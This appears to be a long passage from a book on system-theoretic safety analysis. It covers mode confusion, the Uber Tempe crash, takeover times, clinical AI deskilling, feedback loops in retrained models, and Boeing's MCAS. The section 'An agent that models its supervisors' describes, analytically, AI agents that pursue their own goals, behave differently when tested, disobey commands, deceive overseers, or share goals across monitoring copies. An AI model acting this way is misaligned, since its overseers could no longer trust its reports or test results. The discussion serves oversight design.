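Automated systems often have several modes, and the same command can have a different effect in each. Mode confusion occurs when a person gives a command suited to one mode while the system is in another.

In January 1992 an Airbus A320 approaching Strasbourg descended far too steeply and hit a mountain, killing 87 people. Pilots used one knob to set either the angle of descent or its rate, depending on the autopilot's mode. Investigators thought the crew had probably meant to set an angle of 3.3 degrees. In the other mode the display showed 33 for 3,300 feet per minute, about four times the rate the crew wanted. Airbus later changed the display to show all four digits. The soldier at Kandahar whose GPS unit had restarted in navigation mode made a similar mistake.

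Basic STPA represents a person much as it represents a program, with a process model and a way of choosing commands. In 2017 Megan France, then a graduate student at MIT, proposed an extension for human controllers. For each unsafe control action, the analyst asks how the person chose it, what the person believed at the time, and how those beliefs formed or became outdated. The beliefs may be about the current state of the process, how it behaves, or its surroundings.

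Separating the beliefs helps the analyst choose a remedy. If the Strasbourg crew did not know that the knob had two functions, they needed training. If they knew but were wrong about which mode was active, a better display would have helped more. The extension doesn't estimate how often people will make such a mistake, so a designer choosing between two displays still has to test them on pilots.

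### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) explained why supervision can get harder as automation improves. The tasks that designers can't automate tend to be rare and difficult, and automation takes away the routine work that would have prepared the operator for them.

An operator who runs a plant by hand keeps a current picture of it in her head. Bainbridge noted that such operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to build this picture. A supervisor who takes over in an emergency has to act without it. If she is also out of practice, she may overshoot and make the process oscillate. She then can't easily tell whether a bad reading comes from the original fault or from her own correction.

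Watching is difficult too. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. An alarm can monitor the readings instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators log the readings doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

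Bainbridge wrote that a person who has to check a computer's decisions can face "an impossible task". A company may install the computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account. The supervisor then can't repeat its calculations in time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. If the company automated the task because human judgement wasn't good enough, the supervisor has little to judge by.

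People can supervise some, but not all, of the decisions made by a component that outperforms them. For example, a passenger who could never drive as well as the software can still see that the car is heading for a pedestrian.

### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software, was travelling at about 44 miles per hour with one operator behind the wheel. The timeline below comes from the National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

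| Seconds before impact | Software's classification of Herzberg | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | None yet | Operator looks down |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Radar detects her outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Software treats her as stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Software treats her as stationary, then as moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object in turn | Prediction keeps changing |
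| 2.6 | Bicycle | Software treats her as stationary, then as moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Software recognises an emergency and holds back the brakes |
| 1 | Bicycle | Operator looks up |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Alarm sounds and software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | Bicycle | Operator turns the wheel |

The radar detected Herzberg early enough for the car to stop. But whenever the software changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not determine that she was crossing. It treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that a bicycle in a traffic lane would follow the lane. It had to classify someone consistently as a pedestrian before it could predict that they would cross outside a crosswalk, and it never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian.

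Uber had designed the software to delay braking. When only hard braking would prevent a collision, the software waited one second to rule out a false alarm or let the operator take over. It did not signal to the operator that the wait had begun. If the hardest braking it was permitted to use could no longer prevent the collision after that second, it only sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually.

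A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that the pause made little difference by itself, because Uber also limited how quickly the braking could build up, to 5 m/s² per second. If the car had braked within that limit from the moment the software recognised the emergency, the impact speed would have been about 35 miles per hour instead of 39. Uber raised the limit to 20 m/s² per second after the crash. With that limit and the same maximum braking of 7 m/s², the impact speed would have been about 23 miles per hour.

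The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, which Uber switched off whenever its software was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes were not able to prioritise one command over a conflicting one. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, repeated the scenario on a closed course and found that the car either missed the dummy or slowed down considerably.

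### What "operator error" leaves out

The NTSB identified the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down toward her phone, once for 26.5 seconds straight. Her account was streaming a television show for the whole trip. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

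If Uber had only replaced the operator, the next one would have had the same job. Two people had previously shared the work, one watching the road while the other recorded unusual events, but about five months before the crash Uber gave both tasks to one person. Fortune (2019) reports that Cruise used two people in each test car. A second person could have spotted Herzberg, and would presumably have objected to the operator watching a television show.

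Uber filmed its operators, but supervisors seldom checked the recordings unless someone had reported a problem. Even so, in less than a year they caught 18 operators breaking the rule against phones. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had looked at this operator's recordings before the crash. She had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode and had received a reward for her performance.

Uber also trained its operators to expect people crossing away from crosswalks, and used motorised dummies to practise for this. Its software could not assign the goal of crossing the road to a pedestrian who was away from a crosswalk. The company therefore knew about the hazard and relied largely on the operator to handle it.

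The operator's distraction doesn't quite fit the NTSB's description of it as a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people stop checking a system that rarely fails. She put her phone in place before setting off, and the show was already streaming when the car reached the public road, so her attention did not fade after half an hour of dull monitoring. Her earlier trips may have convinced her that watching television was safe, but the recordings can't confirm this. Although she broke a rule, Uber had given her a job in which people were likely to break it, and dismissing her does not change that job.

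### How quickly people take over

About 19 minutes before the crash, Uber's software had alerted the same operator that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. This is close to the average in experiments. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The mean time from an alert or a dangerous event until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button was 2.72 seconds across 520 experimental conditions.

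They also compared conditions within the same study:

| Condition | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Doing a visual task with hands free | +0.29 s |
| Having eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s |
| Receiving an alert, compared with none | −0.58 s |
| Hearing the alert, compared with only seeing it | −1.41 s |
| Taking over for the second time | −1.00 s |

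The figures for closed eyes and for audible alerts are each based on five or fewer studies. Only five of the 129 studies used real cars. Almost all the others used simulators, where a driver who reacts slowly is in no danger.

An average also hides the drivers most likely to crash. *Transition from automated to manual driving* (Martens and Zhang, 2020) points out that some drivers take much longer than the mean, and that collisions are outliers. Suppose response times have a mean of 2.7 seconds and a standard deviation of one second, and follow a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses. One driver in 100 would then need more than 5.8 seconds. At 45 miles per hour, a car travels 54 m in 2.7 seconds and 117 m in 5.8 seconds.

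A fast response is not necessarily a good one. Zhang and colleagues measured when drivers intervened, not whether they intervened correctly. Drivers took 1.35 seconds longer on average to intervene when they had more time available, and some may have used the extra time to look around first.

Given these results, Uber's one-second pause looks like a poor way to hand over control. The mean takeover time was 2.25 seconds even in urgent situations, so most operators would have taken over too late, with or without an alert.

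They also make the NTSB's verdict on the operator seem a little less certain. The NTSB calculated that she needed to brake hard within 1.9 seconds of coming out of the bend before the crash site. That limit may be slightly strict, because the car could stop in about 70 feet, which would have given her about 2.6 seconds. Either way, an average driver's reaction time would have been close to the limit. To brake in time, she would have needed to be watching the road with her foot over the brake, as Uber's procedures required.

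### Loss of skill

Doctors have begun to test Bainbridge's warning about lost practice. During a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel for polyps, growths that may turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the video. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, a 2026 review, reports that in randomised trials doctors find more polyps with AI, especially very small ones. Researchers don't yet know whether finding the small ones saves lives.

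In *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology* in 2025, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after doctors began using it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, another 2026 review, gives their results for 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In the three months before the AI arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a polyp that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, the rate was 22.4% in the colonoscopies they did without AI.

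The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the study was not randomised, and the patients may have differed between the two periods. Doctors may also have used the AI for patients they thought likely to have polyps, leaving fewer polyps to find in the others.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors before, during and after a period with AI. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

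| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they used it. They seem to have kept part of the gain afterwards, but three who had started with below-average rates did very few colonoscopies in the last phase. After allowing for differences among doctors and among patients, the researchers found no significant lasting change in either direction.

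This does not refute the Polish result. The margin of error for the experienced Norwegian doctors allows for a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. They had also stopped using AI altogether, while the Polish doctors were presumably still using it for other patients and may have come to depend on it. Neither study addresses Bainbridge's longer-term worry that the first people to supervise an automated system rely on skills they learned by doing the work themselves, and that their successors will never have those skills.

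Some loss of skill may be acceptable if the AI is usually available. Suppose the AI raises detection by five percentage points when it is on, and the loss of skill lowers detection by six when it is off. Pedersen and colleagues planned their trial around the same five-point gain. Patients would benefit overall as long as doctors used the AI in more than 55% of colonoscopies.

### Observing and controlling

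*Striving for safety* (Flach, Carroll and colleagues, 2015) treats safe work as a continuous loop of observing and controlling. People need to be able to tell what state a system is in and to change it, and each ability depends on the other. These loops are also nested. At Tempe, the operator was not watching the road and her supervisors were not watching her, so both loops were open.

One example is the floor of a fast-food kitchen. Many restaurants use enzyme cleaners that work only with cold water, but most people believe hot water cleans better. In one study, 62% of employees with these cleaners said they used warm or hot water. The floor stays slippery, but managers are rarely there for the night-time mopping and may hear only about the worst falls, so workers get little feedback to correct their mental model.

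The researchers who studied the restaurants recommended changes in management and a dispenser that supplies only cold water. With the dispenser, a new employee can clean the floor properly without knowing anything about enzymes. The same approach works for automation. If a car brakes for pedestrians by itself, its operator doesn't need to know which ones the driving software will misclassify.

Flach and colleagues add that almost every decision also communicates something. When Uber removed the second operator, the remaining one could reasonably have concluded that watching the road had become less important.

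### Why removing people can be worse

Accident records are an incomplete measure of human supervision because they often omit successful interventions. In the 18 months before the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars were involved in 37 crashes and other incidents in autonomous mode. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car. The test car hit something in only two, once because the operator had swerved to avoid an oncoming vehicle. Operators may have prevented many other collisions that do not appear in this count.

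A company that removes its supervisors may also lose abilities it didn't know it was using. Someone on board the Cruise taxi that dragged a woman after a collision might have stopped it. Yet Waymo's cars, with nobody at the wheel, injure fewer people than human drivers do. A person would have had more time to help in the Cruise case, because the taxi could have waited for them after the collision, whereas a car that has to avoid a collision may have only a second.

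Bainbridge similarly argued that people can handle a failure if they can safely leave the process for several minutes while they work out what is wrong. A failure that unfolds within seconds needs a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she wrote, they should not build the process.

### Approving what an AI agent does

An AI agent that works through software tools can often wait while a person checks each command for danger. Suppose a programmer has to approve 300 commands a day, and one command in 3,000 would do serious damage. She will see a dangerous one about every ten working days. At ten seconds per command, she will spend 50 minutes a day reviewing commands, almost all of them harmless, and she will probably stop reading them carefully.

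If the agent had to ask only before irreversible actions, its supervisor might have five decisions a day. She could then spend ten minutes on each without increasing her total effort. This works only if something more reliable than the agent, such as a fixed list of commands, determines which actions are irreversible.

A supervisor also needs information from outside the agent. If an agent is about to delete the wrong folder because it has confused two names, its summary will probably contain the same mistake. A list of the files the command would delete, taken directly from the file system, gives the supervisor a chance to notice the mistake.

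### Designs that help

Uber's changes after the crash improved several parts of the loop. It put a second person back in each car and left the Volvo's emergency braking on. A new camera system alerted both the operator and a supervisor when the operator looked away for several seconds. Uber also cut its maximum test speed from 45 to 25 miles per hour. At 25 miles per hour, a car travels 30 m during an average takeover and then needs less than a third of the distance to stop that it would need at 45.

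Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand briefly in each shift, or having them practice on a simulator. She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because a system that quietly compensates for a growing fault can hide it until nobody can correct it. The supervisors of the most reliable systems may need the most training, since they see the fewest failures at work.

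### How to test a human check

A company can introduce faults without warning and count how many its supervisors catch in time. Airport security does something similar, using software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. Supervisors would have to catch 29 out of 29 faults to show with 95% confidence that they catch at least 90%. Showing that they catch at least 99% would take 299 out of 299.

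The test also has to make faults rare, because people are worse at noticing failures in systems that seldom fail. Someone who sees a fault every ten minutes in a test will probably do better than someone who sees one a year at work. But if real faults occur once in 10,000 decisions, a test with 29 faults would take 290,000 decisions, so a practical compromise is to test at several rates and see how quickly performance drops as faults become rarer. Bainbridge warned that artificially increasing a computer's failures would make operators distrust it, so it is better to run these tests in a simulator than in a working plant.

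The faults should resemble the ones the automation misses. Suppose operators notice 95% of pedestrians overall but only 50% of those in dark clothes at night, whom the software also tends to miss. The relevant figure is 50%, because the company needs the operator mainly for pedestrians the software misses.

A supervisor can catch faults and still cause accidents. An operator who brakes at every shadow, for example, would not miss a pedestrian but would cause rear-end collisions. The company should therefore compare crashes and needless interventions with the supervisor, without one, and with an automatic safeguard instead. Uber already had such a safeguard to compare, the emergency braking system in its Volvo.

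## Can the approach handle components that learn?

After the Tempe crash, investigators found that Uber's software had failed to predict Elaine Herzberg's path because of rules that an engineer could find and correct. If the software had learned from recorded examples how pedestrians move, there might have been no such rules. This is a problem for STPA, because its users explain a dangerous command by asking how the controller represented the situation and why it acted when it did.

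### Where learning enters the loop

A learned component can do several jobs in a control loop. An artificial pancreas, for example, measures a diabetic patient's blood sugar and pumps in insulin. A learned component could take over any part of this:

- Sensing. It turns the sensor's raw signal into a blood sugar reading. If the reading is too high, even a perfect dosing rule will give too much insulin.
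- The process model. It predicts how the patient's blood sugar will respond to a dose. If it learned mostly from adults, its predictions may be wrong for children.
- The rule that picks actions. It chooses the dose.

One neural network may do all of these jobs, leaving engineers no separate reading or prediction to check. Training operates at a level above the control loop and can change every part of it. A fixed maximum dose limits the harm from a bad decision wherever the mistake began, but a doctor can't use it to predict whether next month's software will make more mistakes than this month's.

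### Training as a control loop

Training is itself a control process. Developers control the model through the data, the reward and settings such as the size of each learning step, and evaluations give them feedback. If the results are poor, they change the data or the reward and train again. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) divides this process into data preparation, training, evaluation and deployment, after which data from daily use may feed the next round.

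A reward is an unusual kind of command because it assigns points to outcomes without forbidding any of them. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and gradually favours the ones that earn the most points. Suppose the developers of an automatic brake subtract 100 points when the car hits a person and 1 point when it brakes unnecessarily. If the chance that a person is ahead is p, driving on loses 100p points on average and braking loses 1 − p. The best policy is to brake whenever p is above about 1%.

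If passengers complain about sudden stops, the developers might raise the second penalty to 20 points. The best policy would then brake only when p is above about 17%, so the car would drive on when there is a one-in-seven chance of hitting someone, although nobody decided that this was acceptable.

The evaluation may not reveal the problem, because the new version will do very well if the developers score it with the same points. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, describe the general case, in which developers intend one goal but reward another, and their tests do not distinguish between the two. A separate count of people hit in simulation would be better feedback because it does not depend on the points.

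### Beliefs that nobody can read

An analyst can look up a thermostat's estimate of the temperature because the thermostat stores it as a number. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, stress that learned components differ greatly in how easily they can be inspected. One system they studied uses linear regression, which multiplies each of a patient's measurements by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Anyone can read the weights and see which measurements trigger the alarm.

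A large neural network has too many weights for this, and usually no single weight corresponds to an idea such as "pedestrian". People involved in the projects told Rismani and colleagues that they could see and control little of what the models had learned.

Testing can still show when a network gives a wrong command, but without an explanation, an analyst can't tell which untested situations will produce the same mistake. She can try to look inside the network or analyse everything around it, and researchers have adapted STPA for each approach.

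### DeepSTPA

Qi and colleagues reviewed 31 papers on STPA for systems with learned components. All but two analysed only the system in use, and none looked inside the learned component. Their own version, DeepSTPA, extends the control structure to include the stages of development and the layers of the neural network.

The approach has been tried on an emergency brake trained by reinforcement learning. Analysis of the development stages identified unsafe actions by the developers, such as leaving a secondary goal out of the reward or choosing the wrong training settings. Analysis of the neural network's layers identified more technical unsafe actions. For example, a layer that scans its input in overly large steps may miss details that later layers need.

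Adding the development stages is worthwhile because a diagram of the finished car does not show who wrote the reward. Adding the layers is less helpful because they don't show what a network has learned, and two networks with identical layers can behave very differently if they learned from different data. Some of the resulting safety requirements are also standard practice. For example, one is to let the program learn again from stored experience, which the training process in the case study already included.

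Qi and colleagues rate DeepSTPA as comprehensive in finding hazards and ordinary STPA as partial, but they acknowledge that DeepSTPA takes more time and is harder to use. They judged their own method against another team's published analysis of a simpler braking loop. An analyst who adds controllers to a diagram will always find more unsafe actions, so this comparison has the same weakness as the earlier ones that counted hazards.

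### Systems that adjust themselves

Some systems change their own settings while they run. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (Diemert and Weber, 2023) distinguishes the managed system, which does the work, from the managing system, which adjusts it. In the paper's simplest example, one controller keeps the water in a heater at the right temperature and another changes how strongly the first one reacts. If the second controller receives late information about the water flow, it may choose settings for the wrong conditions and let the water overheat. Diemert and Weber found that most earlier hazard analyses assumed the managing system would work correctly.

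They sort adaptations into four types:

- Type 0 does not affect any safety function. Even so, the software that monitors the system might use so much processor time that a critical task runs late.
- Type I chooses from a list of settings that engineers have already shown to be safe in all conditions.
- Type II also uses a list, but each setting is safe only in certain conditions, which the system has to check first.
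- Type III has no such list, so the system must assess each new option while it runs.

The analyst uses the type to decide what else to examine. For Type II, she asks what happens if the information about conditions is wrong or late. For Type III, she also asks what happens if the system is slow to switch to a safe fallback. A model that retrains itself while in use would belong to Type III because nobody can list its future versions.

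Diemert and Weber applied the method to the water heater and to two systems from the research literature:

| System | Type | Hazards | Unsafe control actions | Loss scenarios | Safety measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water heater | II | 1 | 8 | 12 | 15 |
| Wireless network of security sensors | III | 2 | 29 | 33 | 48 |
| Underwater vehicle | III | 3 | 45 | 60 | 50 |

In one scenario for the underwater vehicle, a sensor begins to take readings more slowly. The managing system detects the change but has a wrong model of how the sensor's accuracy depends on the vehicle's speed, so it runs the vehicle too fast and the measurements become unreliable.

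These results show that an analyst can carry out the method. Diemert and Weber also suggest, from a preliminary evaluation, that it is repeatable and effective, but they did not test whether two analysts would agree or whether it finds more than ordinary STPA. The method assumes a managing system with separate parts for monitoring, analysis, planning and execution, and engineers can inspect the information that passes between those parts. A neural network that maps sensor readings straight to new settings has no such parts, so engineers have no information passing between them to inspect.

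### Analysing the organisation around the model

Rismani and colleagues call their adaptation PHASE, for Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems. Instead of drawing the system boundary around the model, they draw several boundaries around the work of collecting data, building the model and using it. They studied three systems:

- A Dutch warning system that uses linear regression to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in premature babies.
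- A Canadian project that uses reinforcement learning to set insulin doses for an artificial pancreas.
- Programs that turn text into images, which artists use to plan videos.

The sepsis system shows why the approach treats a component's role as changeable. In a hospital where doctors may ignore an alert, it is one more piece of feedback, but in a hospital that requires them to act on it, the software in effect controls the doctors. The software would test as equally accurate in both hospitals, but a false alarm is much more likely to lead to an unnecessary procedure in the second.

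Their nine control diagrams also showed gaps between teams. Developers often used data that another group had collected, with no way to report problems to that group. In other scenarios, retraining or wider use changed what a system could do before anyone had updated its safeguards. The researchers also counted losses that STPA's users seldom consider, such as reduced creativity among artists.

None of the three cases involved an AI agent, and the evidence behind the analyses is uneven. For the sepsis system, the lead author relied mainly on one meeting and a published paper, but the study of image programs involved eight interviews and a workshop with 15 participants. She did all three analyses, and her co-authors and outside experts checked them. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that another analyst's values could change the result, and that a diagram of commands and feedback represents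 collaboration poorly.

The three adaptations would raise different questions about a program that doses insulin. An analyst using DeepSTPA would ask whether the reward penalises dangerously low blood sugar heavily enough. One using Diemert and Weber's adaptation would ask what happens if the program adjusts its dosing rule using old readings. One using PHASE would also ask whether the clinic will tell the developers about a patient who fainted. The methods are useful because an analyst can answer all of these questions without reading the network's weights. But none of them reveals how an opaque network models the patient, so the analyst still has to rely on tests for that part of the control loop.

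### When treatment changes the data

Once a hospital uses a prediction to choose treatments, the training loop and the treatment loop affect each other. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of the intensive-care patients with a certain warning sign die unless they get extra treatment. A model learns this from old records and sends an alert when the risk is at least 30%. Doctors give the treatment only after an alert, and it halves the number of deaths. After each period, the developers retrain the model on the latest records:

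| Period | Model's estimate of the risk | Alert? | Patients with the sign who die |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No model yet | No | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | Yes | 25% |
| 3 | 25% | No | 50% |
| 4 | 50% | Yes | 25% |

The model stops sending alerts because the earlier alerts worked. If the developers pool all the records from the beginning, the estimate falls more slowly but still drops below 30% at the fifth retraining. Accuracy figures can also be misleading, because three-quarters of the patients with alerts survive in the second period, and a monitor that counts every survivor as a false alarm would report that the model is getting worse.

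Akhil Vaid and colleagues simulated this problem with data from 130,000 intensive-care admissions. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports that their models predicted death or acute kidney injury within five days of admission. In one scenario, a hospital used a model to predict deaths and then retrained it. After one retraining, the model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly predicted would survive.

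Gotkine (2023) adds in *No Universally Effective Model-Updating Approach Available in ICU Setting* that the comparison held sensitivity at 90%, so the model still flagged nine out of ten patients who had the outcome. The harm was therefore extra false alarms. If specificity had started at 80%, the proportional loss of 9% to 39% would raise false alarms per 1,000 patients without the outcome from 200 to between 272 and 512.

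In a second scenario, the hospital used a model that predicted kidney injury before it created one that predicted deaths. The later model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity. Two teams can therefore spoil each other's data without ever meeting. The simulation can't show how large the effect is in a real hospital, where it depends on how often doctors follow the alerts and how well the treatment works.

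Vaid recommended that hospitals record which patients a prediction has affected, according to HealthITAnalytics' *Predictive Models May Negatively Impact the Performance of Future Tools*. Developers could then separate treated patients from untreated ones. This is necessary but may not be enough, because if every patient with an alert gets the treatment, the new records contain no untreated patients with alerts for comparison.

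Retraining is still useful when the data change for reasons unrelated to the model. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* describes a test on past records, where predictions could not influence which children doctors admitted. The researchers measured how often a model predicted a higher risk of admission for a child who was admitted than for one who was sent home. Without retraining, this figure fell from 85.2% in 2019 to 79.9% in 2024. With weekly retraining, it fell only from 85.1% to 83.8%, and monthly retraining worked about as well on average.

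Before retraining, developers therefore need to know whether the world changed on its own or because of the model. Someone also has to monitor for such changes. *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, an interview study, notes that even new laboratory equipment can make a model's predictions fail, and its title suggests that noticing this may be nobody's job.

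### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers ask for permission to make future changes to an AI device when they first apply to sell it. The current guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August 2025 and follows a final version from December 2024. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that a manufacturer with an approved plan can make the changes the plan covers without a new application for each one. Other changes may still require a new application.

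According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, a plan describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop, validate and introduce them, and assesses their effects. A plan for the imaginary intensive-care model might allow the manufacturer to retrain it on newer records from adult patients. It would specify the tests that each version must pass and what to do if a version fails. The plan would not cover using the model for children.

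In control terms, the plan is a constraint on the training loop. The FDA cannot inspect models that do not exist yet, so it approves the kinds of change and the tests for them. This is stricter than letting a device retrain itself freely and more practical than fully reviewing every update. The US law firm Knobbe Martens notes that the guidance itself is not legally binding.

How well the constraint works depends on the test. In the intensive-care example, the retrained model predicts a 25% risk, and 25% of the patients in the latest records died. The model would pass a test that compares its estimates with recent outcomes, and the alerts would then stop. It would fail the same test on records from before the first model was used, because half of those patients died.

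A manufacturer should therefore keep some test records that no model has influenced. But those records age, and new drugs may really have lowered the risk. When a new version fails on the old records, the manufacturer has to work out whether the model or the test is out of date.

### An agent that models its supervisors

A capable AI agent might model the people who supervise it and pursue goals that differ from theirs, whereas a patient's blood sugar does not depend on what the insulin pump's designers expect it to do. The agent's behaviour in a test would then be weak evidence of its behaviour elsewhere. Passing 299 out of 299 tests would support a claim of 99% reliability only if the agent acts the same way when nobody is testing it.

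Barrett and colleagues use STAMP to classify how people could lose control of a system that contains AI. They consider one loop, with human supervisors above the system, and sort the causes by where they arise:

| Part of the loop | Examples of causes |
|---|---|
| Supervisors' rules for acting | Safety limits are missing or vague. Supervisors react too slowly, depend too much on the system to stop it, or relax the limits after a quiet period. |
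| Supervisors' process model | Supervisors are wrong about the AI's goals or abilities, or do not notice that conditions have changed since training. |
| The system that contains the AI | The AI has different goals, or ranks the intended goals differently, and follows only the commands that suit them. |
| Actuators, sensors and delays | Commands or feedback are wrong, late or missing. |

Much of this also applies to ordinary organisations. Cruise's managers, for instance, could have stopped their taxis but chose not to. Barrett and colleagues also include a case in which an AI disobeys a command because obeying it would create a hazard. The stall protection on the Hudson flight similarly limited what the captain could do. A supervisor who sees only that the AI refused a command cannot tell whether the refusal prevented harm or caused it.

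The categories overlap. Barrett and colleagues list an AI with its own goals under the system that contains it, but in a worked example in the same study they attribute this to the supervisors' process model. Both descriptions are reasonable, since the AI has the wrong goals and the supervisors don't know it. The remedies differ, however, because giving the supervisors better information would not change the AI's goals, and retraining the AI would not help the supervisors find out whether the retraining had worked.

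Barrett and colleagues defend the use of STPA by comparing AI with people, who are also hard to read and sometimes deceive. A chief executive can control an organisation that knows far more than she does. They concede that AI may differ in speed, in how hard it pursues a goal, and in how widely it can deceive. Another difference is that a chief executive can question employees with different interests, while copies of one AI model may share the same goals. Using one copy to check another could therefore fail in the same way as the duplicate guidance units on Ariane 5.

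Barrett and colleagues also concede that their study covers only the period when a system is in use, and leaves out groups of AI agents and the companies and regulators above the supervisors. It does not address alignment, the problem of giving an AI the goals its designers intend. They don't claim that their list is complete or better than one from another method, and they leave open whether the approach would work for an AI at least as capable as people. Their demonstration uses an imaginary intelligence agency that searches chat messages for bomb threats with AI, and it shows only that they could apply their own categories.

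They argue that if a very capable AI turned out to be uncontrollable, drawing the control structure could still help designers realise this and decide not to build it. That is possible, but a diagram with an arrow for every command and report can look sound even when the reports are unreliable. The analyst also has to ask whether the agent could influence each report. If it could influence all of them, the supervisors have no independent way to observe what they are supposed to control. They would then need limits that hold whatever the agent's goals are, such as a run-time filter on its actions, and the filter would need information that doesn't come from the agent.

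## Can companies and regulators work as controllers?

Leveson took from Rasmussen the principle that a control system can perform no better than its measuring channel. The principle also applies to regulators. The company being regulated usually decides what to test, writes up the results and sends them to the regulator, and bad results can cost the company a lot of money.

### What Boeing told the FAA

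Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. On each flight, a sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, and a program called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) responded by repeatedly pushing the nose down. Each aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

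Boeing relied on the pilots as the backup. The NTSB reported in September 2019 that Boeing had expected them to notice an unwanted movement and correct it with the ordinary controls. Boeing tested this in a simulator by producing the movement without simulating the sensor fault, so it in effect tested the pilots with everything else working. In the accidents, the false reading also made the control column shake and set off warnings about airspeed and altitude, so the crews had several problems to sort out at once.

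Boeing assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds, as federal guidance allowed. The transport committee of the US House of Representatives found in its final report of September 2020 that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and called the result catastrophic. Boeing did not give the FAA this result.

During development, Boeing also extended MCAS to lower speeds and let it move the tail surface about four times as far. In a 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department, the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had misled the FAA group that sets training requirements about this change. The manuals and the training therefore left MCAS out, and pilots had no model of it at all. (A jury later acquitted one of the two of fraud.)

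The FAA also lets some Boeing employees check the company's designs on the agency's behalf. This gives the FAA access to engineers who know the aircraft far better than its own staff could, but Boeing pays them. The House committee cites a 2016 survey in which 39% of respondents had perceived possible undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. The FAA learns about Boeing's designs through these employees, so the results should have worried anyone who relied on their reports.

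Better information would not have been enough, because the FAA, like Cruise's managers, had the feedback and the power to ground a fleet but chose to wait. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody corrected MCAS. It reminded pilots of the emergency procedure and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The second crash came about three months after that estimate.

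### What a good score leaves open

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, report that Boeing pointed regulators to the good record of the same subsystem in a military tanker. That record described a component in a different aircraft. They argue that AI developers make a similar mistake when they treat test scores as evidence of safety. (AUC, the "area under the curve", is a common measure of a model's accuracy.)

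Kroll and colleagues accept that responsible design needs benchmarks, filters, deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and alignment training, but deny that these can establish safety on their own. They cite a program that selected American patients for extra care by using past treatment costs to measure how ill they were. Less had been spent on Black patients than on others with the same conditions, so the program underestimated their needs, and it could have done so even if it predicted costs well.

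The same mistake can happen in management. A test by Silicon Valley Bank's risk staff showed that rising interest rates would badly hurt the bank. They responded by changing the assumptions in their risk model. In control terms, the bank changed its process model to match its goals. About two and a half years later, the bank sold bonds at a loss as rates rose, depositors rushed to withdraw their money, and the bank collapsed.

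Appointing an official critic may not prevent this. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which a devil's advocate had little effect because the others knew the dissent was only a role. They recommend critics who have access to information, protection from retaliation and real influence over decisions. They also want organisations to agree beforehand which concerns will be decisive, so that nobody has to argue for them again under a deadline.

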